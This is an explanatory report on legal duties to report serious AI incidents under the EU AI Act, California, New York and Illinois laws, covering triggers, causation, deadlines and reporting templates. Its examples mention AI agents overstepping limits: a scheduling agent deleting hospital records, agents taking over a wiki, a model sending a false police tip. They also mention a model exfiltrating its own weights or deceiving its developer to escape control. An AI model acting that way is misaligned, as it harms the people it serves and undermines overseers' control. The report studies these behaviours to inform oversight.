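# Duties of AI developers to report serious incidents: what the laws require, what their thresholds miss and what the reports could show

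## What a duty to report incidents consists of

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority when a product or activity has caused serious trouble or, in some versions, nearly caused it. Airlines, hospitals and drug makers have long had such duties, but they are new for developers of artificial intelligence (AI). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union (EU) had adopted one for general-purpose AI, meaning models that serve many different tasks. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with incident reporting, which are the subject of AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's duty is part of the AI Act, its general law on AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on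 serious AI incidents* (2025), the duty's stated aims are to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust.

The laws differ in wording, but each sets out who must report, which systems are covered, what kind of event must be reported, how strong the causal link must be, when the report is due, who receives it, who may read it, and what the penalty is for not reporting.

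An invented case illustrates the parts of the duty. A hospital uses an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by operating other software on its own) to manage outpatient appointments. A software company sells the agent under its own name and runs it on a language model from a large AI developer. On Friday evening, 6 March, a manager asks the agent to tidy up duplicate bookings, and it starts deleting the appointment records themselves. On Monday morning a clerk finds the gaps and stops the agent, and the IT staff restore the records from a backup before any patient is harmed. Wei and Heim's list of real cases includes a similar one, in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

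### Who reports, and about which systems

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. California and New York instead put the duty on the frontier developer, the firm that trained the underlying model, so in those states neither the software company nor the hospital has to file a report.

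The clerk, however, is the one who saw the deletion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that mandatory duties typically bind businesses, while users and the public may report voluntarily. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If the hospital restores its calendar and tells nobody, the firm that would owe the report may never learn of the deletion.

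A reporting law can define the systems it covers by their use or by the amount of computing used to train them. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, those used in areas or products that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit or medical devices. An agent that only books appointments probably falls outside that list, but the same agent would fall inside it if it decided which emergency patients doctors see first. That change of job makes no difference in California, where the law covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the agent ran on a model below that threshold, the Californian duty would not apply, whatever the agent did to the hospital. The EU also has a separate duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25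 operations.

### Harm, malfunction and near miss

Most of the argument about these laws concerns the event that triggers a report. A harm trigger requires a report only if someone or something has been harmed. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" uses this kind of trigger. It covers an incident or malfunction only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) read the definition as based mainly on realised harm and excluding near misses. On that reading, the hospital's lost weekend is not reportable, at least if the disruption does not count as irreversible once the calendar has been restored.

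A malfunction trigger requires only that the system has departed from how it should work. The European Commission's draft guidance quotes an example from the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which counts any malfunction or decline in a device's performance as an incident, though manufacturers must report only the serious ones. A newer variant covers AI agents that overstep their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set. The action counts even if it affects no one outside. The deletion would qualify if it was significant enough and went beyond what the manager had asked for. It would not qualify if an attacker had hidden the order to delete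 in an email that the agent read, because the agencies treat such an action as instructed.

A near miss is an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not, and the hospital case is a clear one. Near misses and malfunctions overlap without coinciding, as some changes to the story show:

| What happens | Harm trigger | Malfunction trigger | Near-miss trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the records and staff restore them in time | No | Yes | Yes |
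| A patient misses dialysis and ends up in intensive care | Yes | Yes | No, the harm has happened |
| The agent prints the wrong logo on reminder letters | No | Yes | No |
| The agent correctly carries out a manager's mistaken order to delete, and staff restore the records | No | No | Yes |

Whether an event is a near miss also depends on the kind of incident in question. NIST, NSA and CISA use "control near-miss" for an event that nearly became a control incident. An attempted deletion that the hospital's access settings blocked would be one example. The completed deletion is therefore a full incident in terms of control over the agent, although it is only a near miss in terms of harm to patients.

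California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in four alternative ways. Three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. An agent that hid from a hospital that it had deleted a calendar would fall far short of this. Near misses generally fall outside the definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument with a binding duty to report near misses, and including them is the first recommendation in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

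### The causal link and the clock

Suppose one of the deleted appointments was for a scan, the backup missed it, and the patient dies in May of a tumour the scan might have shown. Under Article 73, an indirect link between the agent and the death is enough. The provider must normally report once it has established a link or a reasonable likelihood of one, but after a death it must report once it suspects one. California's definition covers loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", without the word "indirectly", so a developer could argue that the tumour was the cause. Proof usually comes from an investigation, and a firm that had to report only once it had proof would have little reason to start one. Article 73 requires the provider to report first and then investigate without delay.

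A reporting deadline has a length and a starting point. Article 73 of the EU AI Act ordinarily allows 15 days, but only 10 after a death and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that California allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and that New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

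A deadline's starting point can matter more than its length. Suppose the hospital tells the software company about the deletion on 20 March. A 15-day deadline would end on 21 March if it ran from the deletion, 24 March if it ran from the clerk's discovery, and 4 April if it ran from the company's first knowledge. A 72-hour deadline running from the company's first knowledge would end on 23 March, only a day before the 15-day deadline running from the clerk's discovery. Article 73 counts from the moment the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which leaves some room for dispute about whose knowledge starts the deadline.

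A deadline of this kind does not start until someone notices the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case in which a model from the AI developer Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected the incident in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. A strict deadline for notifying the police would not have shortened the two months before the company detected the incident.

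An initial report is usually enough to meet the deadline. Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete report and complete it later. For the largest general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes further updates every four weeks.

### Recipients, readers and silence

Article 73 reports go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident occurred. If the same agent wipes calendars in Lyon and Milan, a French and an Italian authority each receive one report, and someone has to connect the two. The Act requires national authorities to pass every serious incident on to the Commission. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that providers under the exclusive competence of the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, now report directly to it instead of to a national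 authority. Californian reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The recipient of incident reports does not have to be a regulator. In American aviation, the space agency NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and other staff, and the aviation regulator, with certain exceptions, cannot use them for enforcement. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975. They also note that when the railway regulator copied the model, 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Protection from punishment seems to help, but it does not make unwilling companies take part.

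New York has exempted its reports from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). If the hospital's case became public, another hospital with the same agent could revoke the agent's permission to delete that same afternoon, rather than depend on the authority to pass the warning on. The argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

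Under the EU AI Act, member states set the penalties for providers of AI systems that fail to report, which may range from warnings to fines. India, by contrast, has deliberately separated reporting from punishment. Penalties apply only when a company fails to report an event that is clearly reportable, and companies read definitions closely. Wei and Heim cite research on American data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data, which found that companies did not report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap then had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

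### Quick warning and learning over time

Incident reports can alert an authority to an emergency and help an industry learn how its systems fail. It is hard to set one reporting threshold that suits both purposes.

To act on warnings, the authority needs a small number of quick reports about events that are grave or could soon become so, even if the reports are uncertain and incomplete. Suppose the software company had sent a faulty update to 300 hospitals that Friday. One hospital's loss of its calendar, since restored, is not an emergency, but the other 299 may be about to lose theirs. If the company has to report only after a patient is injured, the report will come after the time when it would have helped most. So the threshold for a warning should require severe potential harm but little proof. It should also allow small events to be counted together. *Designing escalation criteria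 for international AI incident response* (2026) points to EU financial rules that group computer failures with a shared root cause when judging whether they are serious enough to report.

Learning from incidents requires detailed reports of many cases, including routine ones, because severe accidents are too rare to show a pattern. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Hoefer argues that a collection of such cases can show which failures of control recur and which safeguards catch them. A reporting duty meant for learning should therefore have a low threshold, and its deadline can be generous. The threshold should still exclude trivial errors, because an authority that receives a report of every one will stop reading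 them.

One compromise is to set deadlines according to severity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the most benign, with liability protection or "good faith" credits for firms that disclose near misses. The Californian and New York definitions emphasize death and catastrophe, which makes them better suited to raising an alarm than to learning from incidents.

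### What would make reports evidence

The number of incident reports about a system does not by itself show how safe the system is. If an authority holds three reports about one scheduling agent and thirty about a rival, the first agent still might not be safer, for several reasons.

Incidents are also hard to count. The agent in the example deleted thousands of records over one weekend, which could count as one incident or thousands, and the same fault in 30 hospitals could count as one or 30. Sidhu and colleagues list counting among the field's unsolved problems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed standard components for every mandatory report, which would at least make the entries comparable.

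The next element is exposure, the amount of use during which incidents could have occurred, such as miles driven or agent tasks run. If the rival agent handles a hundred times as many bookings, it has the better record despite its thirty reports.

The last item is the reporting probability, the chance that an event which occurs is noticed, judged reportable and filed. The maker of the agent with three reports may simply have poor monitoring. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a firm that relied on its monitors alone would have missed many of them. Researchers can sometimes estimate the reporting probability. In one study, an estimated 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported to the American aviation regulator. Authorities are at an earlier stage with AI.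 In November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In the following sections, "evidence-grade operating data" means records of use and failure complete enough to support a numerical claim about how often a system fails.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report when their agents break out of control, Fischer and Presta write. The duties that exist, or soon will, are these:

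- 2 August 2025: Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It applies.
- 1 January 2026: California's SB 53, for frontier developers. It applies.
- 2 August 2026: Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for high-risk systems. It applies on paper. An amendment of July 2026, the subject of *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Article 73 is not on the list of postponed provisions, but until those dates it has almost nothing to attach to.
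- 1 January 2027: New York's RAISE Act, for frontier developers. It does not apply yet.
- Beginning of 2027: Illinois's SB 315, with essentially the same definition of an incident. It does not apply yet.

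## Article 73 of the EU AI Act: high-risk systems

Nobody has to file a report under Article 73 today, because the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. From December 2027 the duty will start to apply to many systems, including software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The amendment did not change the definition of a serious incident or the reporting deadlines, so companies can already work out what they will have to report.

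### Four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of four kinds of harm. The Act does not define "incident", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples, including misclassification, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The guidance also treats a system as malfunctioning when it performs worse than the provider's technical documentation says it should. Nearly every failure fits one of these descriptions, so in practice whether a provider must report depends on the harm.

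The threshold for harm to health is fairly low, and a single night in hospital would probably meet it. The Commission adapted its interpretation of "serious" from guidance on medical devices. This interpretation includes any condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps a patient there longer, the temporary loss of a bodily function, and unplanned treatment to prevent such harm. A psychological illness counts if it stops the person from carrying on daily life.

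Disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable only if it is serious and irreversible, which excludes most of the failures that come to mind. If an AI system trips a regional power grid and engineers restore the supply by evening, the disruption was serious but not irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible damage include contaminated soil, a wrecked substation that would take years to replace, and the loss of a satellite. The loss of essential records also counts if nobody can reliably restore them, so the hospital's deleted appointments do not qualify.

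A report on a disruption to infrastructure is due within two days, and engineers may not know by then whether the disruption is irreversible. The Commission wants an initial report even so. Authorities would then hear of some disruptions that turn out to be reversible, and those reports will probably be the closest thing to near-miss reports that Article 73 produces.

The third kind of harm is "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". This phrase omits the word "serious", so a literal reading would make a single unlawful rejection of a job applicant reportable. The Commission reads it as covering only infringements that significantly interfere, on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive a stream of reports that call for no action. Its examples are a recruitment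 system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit model that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of some ethnic backgrounds.

The Commission added "large scale" in its draft guidance but put no number on it, so forty rejected applicants might or might not be enough. Guidance cannot change the Act, so a court could still hold that a single grave case is reportable.

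Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. The cost of repair is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission also wants providers to consider cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods. These tests suit buildings and machines better than money or data. If an AI system empties a savings account by mistake, for example, there is no purchase price to compare the loss with. For harm to the environment, the Commission mostly points to existing EU laws on environmental liability and environmental crime.

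### What "indirectly" covers

The failure may lead to the harm "directly or indirectly". The Commission counts the failure as a cause if the harm would not have happened in the same form without it, or probably would not have. This holds even when a human decision comes between the failure and the harm. If software misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on it chooses the wrong treatment, the software's error is an indirect cause of the patient's injury. The same reasoning applies when a recruiter sees only the applicants the software has let through.

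The draft then narrows this by limiting causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a foreseeable way, and by excluding incidents due to users' unexpected errors. Article 3(49) contains no such limit. The doctor in the example also made an error by trusting a wrong result, and the provider is the first to judge whether that error was unexpected. A provider whose manual told doctors to check every scan themselves could argue that it need not report the incident.

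Another of the Commission's examples of indirect causation is a bank refusing a loan because a credit model wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable. The model's error indirectly causes the refusal, but a refused loan is not in itself one of the four harms. The refusal would have to breach fundamental-rights law, and on the Commission's reading the breach would have to be large-scale. A provider who reported every such refusal would report far more than the rest of the draft requires.

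### From awareness to report

The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents immediately. The deadlines in days are outer limits, and providers must also take the severity of the incident into account.

| Serious incident | When to report | Outer limit, counted from awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a person | As soon as the provider or deployer establishes or suspects that the system caused it | 10 days |
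| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Immediately | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days |
| Any other | Once the provider has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states, such as one company using the same unlawful practice in three of them at once. The Commission applies the two-day limit only if the breach is also a serious incident.

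If the provider does not know in which country the incident occurred, it reports to the authority of the country where the deployer has its business. The provider must investigate the incident, including by assessing the risk and taking corrective action. Until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. According to the Commission, such changes can include updating software, overwriting training data and modifying log files. This rule is difficult for a provider if the quickest way to stop the harm is a patch that also destroys the evidence. The provider must inform the authority before applying the patch, but the Act does not require it to wait for permission.

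The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies.

Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, its obligations pass to the deployer, so an employer, for example, might have to investigate software it did not write.

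The draft does not settle whose awareness the reporting deadline runs from. In one paragraph the Commission counts from when the provider becomes aware, and in another from when the "provider/deployer" does. If deployers inform the provider within 24 hours, the difference is about a day. It becomes much larger if the deployer knows the facts but does not recognise them as a serious incident.

### Where another law already requires reports

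If a provider is subject to another EU law with equivalent reporting obligations, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to AI in medical devices, which have their own reporting system. The Commission extends this exception to AI that helps run electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure. Operators in these sectors already report disruptions under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Financial firms report major computer failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

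This reading leaves providers with very little to report under the infrastructure part of the definition, because it exempts the systems most likely to cause a city-wide blackout. The Commission's examples of what providers would still report are a system that cuts power to low-income areas first and one that delays pipe replacement in certain ethnic neighbourhoods. The exemption seems to conflict with an earlier passage in the same draft, where the Commission treats an irreversible disruption that an operator has reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too.

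The exception in the Act also depends on whether the provider itself is subject to the other law, which a software firm that sells a control system to a grid operator may not be. If the firm relied on the Commission's broader reading, the operator would report the blackout to its own regulator, but the authority responsible for AI might never receive a report on the software's part in it.

Article 73 does not cover AI in cars, aircraft and ships, because the rules for those products govern it instead. The Digital Omnibus has moved machinery into the same group, so the draft is out of date in listing machinery as covered. The Commission must add requirements that reflect Article 73 to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

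### The guidance is still a draft

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. The draft has blanks where examples should go, and it postpones the question of how Article 73 fits with several other reporting laws.

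The template is meant to make providers send the same kinds of information to every national authority. Article 73 itself does not require providers to report exposure, such as the number of people their systems assessed.

Much of the criticism concerns vagueness. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, describes broad industry complaints that many terms in the definition are unclear, which makes it hard for companies to build a reporting process around them. An earlier academic article, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, raised the question of how to judge consistently when an incident becomes serious. The 5% floor for property and the list of health conditions partly answer that question, but the term "large scale" is also unclear.

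Respondents to the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* had 500 characters, about 80 words, to explain why they disagreed with a set of examples, and 1,500 to propose new ones. Pandit (2025), in *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*, called the limit "extremely short" and published a longer version of the response from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group. The Commission promised to publish a summary of the results.

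### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, so it does not suspend Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. However, Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and until those rules apply, no system has the high-risk status that Article 73 presupposes. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is in Section 3, so it is also postponed.

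A hiring system on sale today would fall outside Article 73 even if it already counted as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, already exists and plainly covers hiring systems, but Article 111 contains a transitional rule. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the new dates, the Act applies to its provider and deployer only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The bans on certain AI practices are exempt from this rule, but the reporting duty is not. An incident involving such a system may still be reportable under another law, for example as a data breach.

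The transitional rule will matter long after 2027. According to the amendment's preamble, the exemption applies if a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the date. Later units of the same type are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A hiring system that first went on sale in November 2027 could discriminate in 2032 without anyone owing a report under Article 73. Software rarely stays the same for five years, so many products will probably lose the exemption, but providers who want to keep it have a reason to describe every update as minor. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

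Under the amendment, providers normally report to the Commission's AI Office if their own company or corporate group developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it. This would cover a hiring tool that a large AI developer built on its own model, but not a similar tool from a software company that rents the model. Providers of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines also report to the AI Office. As an exception to the same-company rule, providers of AI for critical infrastructure, regulated products and the courts generally still report to national authorities.

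The AI Office must then pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. The Office can also impose fines for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, which would include a failure to report.

### Three cases

Suppose a provider puts a new hiring system on the market in January 2028, and from 1 March it rejects nearly all applicants from one ethnic group. This is close to the Commission's example of a reportable breach, provided the scale is large enough. It would surely be large enough if 300 employers used the system, but might not be if only one small firm did.

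Ethnic discrimination by a hiring system could easily go unnoticed for a year. Each applicant sees one rejection, and the employer sees mainly the people who passed. Finding the pattern requires comparing outcomes by ethnicity, which means handling sensitive personal data. The Omnibus allows deployers to process such data to detect bias, under strict conditions, but expressly does not oblige them to look for it. Providers have more of a duty to examine their data for bias before they sell the system, but checking the training data may not show how the system treats real applicants. The pattern might be discovered only when a rejected applicant complains to an equality body and the body asks for the figures.

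If the equality body informs the provider on 1 March 2029, the report is due by 16 March, a year after the first rejections. If employers in three countries use the system and the case counts as a widespread infringement, the report is due by 3 March. The provider might argue that the reporting period has not started. EU law permits some unequal outcomes if an employer can justify them, so a provider who believes the disparity is lawful could say that it knows of the disparity but not of any infringement. Article 73 lets a provider act on a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused the incident, but it sets no matching standard for how sure the provider must be that someone broke the law, and disputes over late reports will probably centre on this gap.

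In the second case, a bank tests an updated credit model before using it on real applicants and finds that it has swapped two income fields, so that reliable borrowers get poor scores. Misclassification counts as a malfunction, but it has not led to any of the four harms. There is therefore no serious incident and no reporting deadline, however many people the bank would have turned away because of the error.

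Other EU laws take potential harm into account. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers incidents that could significantly disrupt an essential service, and NIS2 covers those capable of causing severe disruption. Under Article 73, a credit error becomes reportable only after it has affected people. If other banks installed the same update a week earlier, the discovery should prompt the provider to check what happened there. But the Article 73 reporting period would start only once the provider, or perhaps one of those banks, became aware of a large-scale breach of rights. If the swapped fields hurt all groups of borrowers alike, there might be no such breach, and the borrowers' losses would fall outside the definition of a serious incident.

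The third case is a general chatbot that gives a user wrong advice about combining two medicines, and the user spends a week in hospital. The harm is serious and the causal link is plausible, but a chatbot for general use is not on the high-risk list, so its provider does not have to report the incident under Article 73. The people likely to notice are the user, the family and the doctors. None of them has a duty under the Act to tell the company, and telling it would not start an Article 73 deadline. The developer of the underlying model may have to report under the separate duty for the largest general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers a July 2026 breach by OpenAI's models to have been reportable under that duty.

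If an employer sets up the same chatbot to rank job applicants, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The employer then legally becomes the chatbot's provider and must report and investigate serious incidents. To do that properly, it would need technical information from the chatbot's maker. Under the amended Act, however, the maker does not have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored this condition would have to explain the model to the authority, but might have no way to examine how it works.

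## Article 55 of the EU AI Act: the largest general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. They must report the incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty applies whatever the model is used for, so it covers chatbots, coding agents and other products that are not on the high-risk list. If a general chatbot's wrong advice puts a user in hospital, for example, Article 73 does not apply, but the company that trained the underlying model may still have to report the case.

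The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (Hennis, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). By the end of August it had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026).

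### From "without undue delay" to a number of days

The Act does not define "undue delay", and the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover the Article 55 duty. The deadlines come from a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose safety and security chapter covers only these models. Much as under Article 73, companies that sign the Code commit to sending a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other harms.

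The Code adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits poorly with the Act, because such breaches are not among the four kinds of harm listed in Article 3(49). The theft of a model's weights may therefore not be a serious incident in the legal sense if no further harm follows, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A signatory could argue that it must report a breach only when it leads to one of the four harms. But the five-day rule would then add little, because those harms already have their own reporting deadlines. The more natural reading is that signatories have promised to report serious breaches even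 when none of the four harms follows, though it is doubtful whether the Commission could fine a company for breaking a promise that goes beyond the Act.

All the deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. If a company read about a death in March but discovered only in May, from its own logs, that the person had been talking to its chatbot, the 10 days would start in May. As under Article 73, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the death is enough.

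The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, with an analysis of the root cause, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. If a company learns on 1 March 2027 that its model has attacked another firm's servers, its first report is due by 6 March. If it files that day, updates are due by 3 April and 1 May. If it then resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July.

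The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company first judges for itself whether it has done this. Until the incident is resolved, the company has to include the root cause in its updates only "as available", so the most informative part of the report may arrive many months after the event.

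### How providers are to look for incidents

Because the reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, it gives the company little reason to look hard for incidents. Samwald and colleagues therefore included some duties to search. Signatories must review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that build on their models, how to report an incident to them or to the authorities. If they sell products based on their own model, they must monitor the model in those products.

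Signatories must consider a list of other methods but don't have to use them. The list includes collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who find flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. None of this obliges the hospital in the earlier example, or the software company that sold it the scheduling agent, to tell the model's developer about the deleted appointments.

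Signatories must keep the relevant documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. They also acknowledge in the Code that information about the lead-up to an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of it, so they have to start recording before anything goes wrong. But the Code does not specify which logs to keep. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve. It also points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, which leaves the company to investigate its own model.

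### Providers that have not signed

Article 55 applies to providers whether or not they sign the Code. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out, PPC Land reported, but the duty still covers any Meta model that meets the criteria. Meta has not committed to the Code's reporting deadlines of two, five, 10 or 15 days, or to its four-weekly updates. It can show compliance in another way, but would have to persuade the AI Office that its own procedure is adequate.

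The Code's deadlines would probably still matter in a dispute. If a company that had not signed took five weeks to report a death, the AI Office could point out that its competitors report deaths within 10 days. The company could reply that a voluntary document cannot define a statutory term, and no court has yet settled the point. Signing is not a complete defence either, because under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

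### The template, field by field

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, with fields that follow the Code's list of required information (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission said it aimed for consistent and transparent reporting (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). The list has nine items, and the right-hand column shows what each could contribute to an estimate of how often a model fails.

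| What the provider reports | First due | Use for estimating a failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | First report | Allows a count per month or year |
| Harm and who suffered it | First report | Separates grave incidents from lesser ones |
| Chain of events | First report | Helps to separate the model's part from human or software errors |
| Model involved | First report | Essential, since a rate has to belong to a particular model |
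| Material showing the model's involvement | First report | Indicates how firm the link is |
| The provider's response | First report | Dates a fix, so that analysts can compare the periods before and after it |
| Recommendations to the authorities | First report | None |
| Root cause, with the inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | Final report, or an update once available | Groups incidents by type of failure |
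| Related patterns, such as data on near misses | Final report, or an update once available | Adds smaller and more numerous events |

These items describe individual incidents fairly well, but none of them covers how much the model is used. If the AI Office received 12 reports about a model in a year, it could not tell whether that meant one incident per million tasks or one per 100 million. It might find part of the answer in the separate safety reports that signatories file about each model, which must describe how people have used it. The Code also lists the numbers of business users and end users as possible sources of systemic risk, but it does not require providers to report the number of tasks.

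The probability that an incident is reported is also missing. Estimating it would require knowing how the provider found each incident, for example through its own monitoring, a customer's complaint or a newspaper, and what share of the model's activity it monitors. A provider that learned of all 12 incidents from the press has probably missed others.

The list also lacks the date on which the provider became aware of its model's involvement, although every deadline runs from that date. The Commission's form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate entries for the dates when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the provider became aware that it was reportable. It also has a field for whether the report is initial, a follow-up or final. act legal remarks that one would expect the same field in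 the template for general-purpose models. Without it, someone counting documents could mistake three reports on one incident for three incidents.

The Code allows a provider to put several similar incidents into one report if they occur within the reporting period, so a count of reports could also understate the number of incidents unless the provider lists each one. Researchers outside the AI Office may not be able to make a count at all, since the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what signatories submit.

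### Near misses

The Act never mentions near misses, but the Code calls for data on them in the last item of the list above. That item covers only patterns that the provider can reasonably connect to a serious incident that happened, so the provider doesn't have to file an incident report for a near miss unconnected to such an incident.

Near misses may reach the AI Office by another route, the company's safety report on its model. Hennis points to three other passages in the Code that mention near misses, all about how a company manages risk. If a near miss seriously undermines the company's case that its model's risks are acceptable, the company must update the report and explain why in a list of changes. The AI Office gets access to the new version within five business days after the company approves it. The company itself judges whether a near miss has seriously undermined its case, and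 one that has not would not trigger an update.

Providers can also report more than they have to. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. Hennis suggests that OpenAI could file without much risk because the Code's signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That may be part of the reason, but a company already under scrutiny for other incidents also has an interest in looking cooperative. The Commission did not disclose when OpenAI filed the report or under which provision, so the case does not show how the AI Office interprets the threshold.

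### A duty for models, a definition for systems

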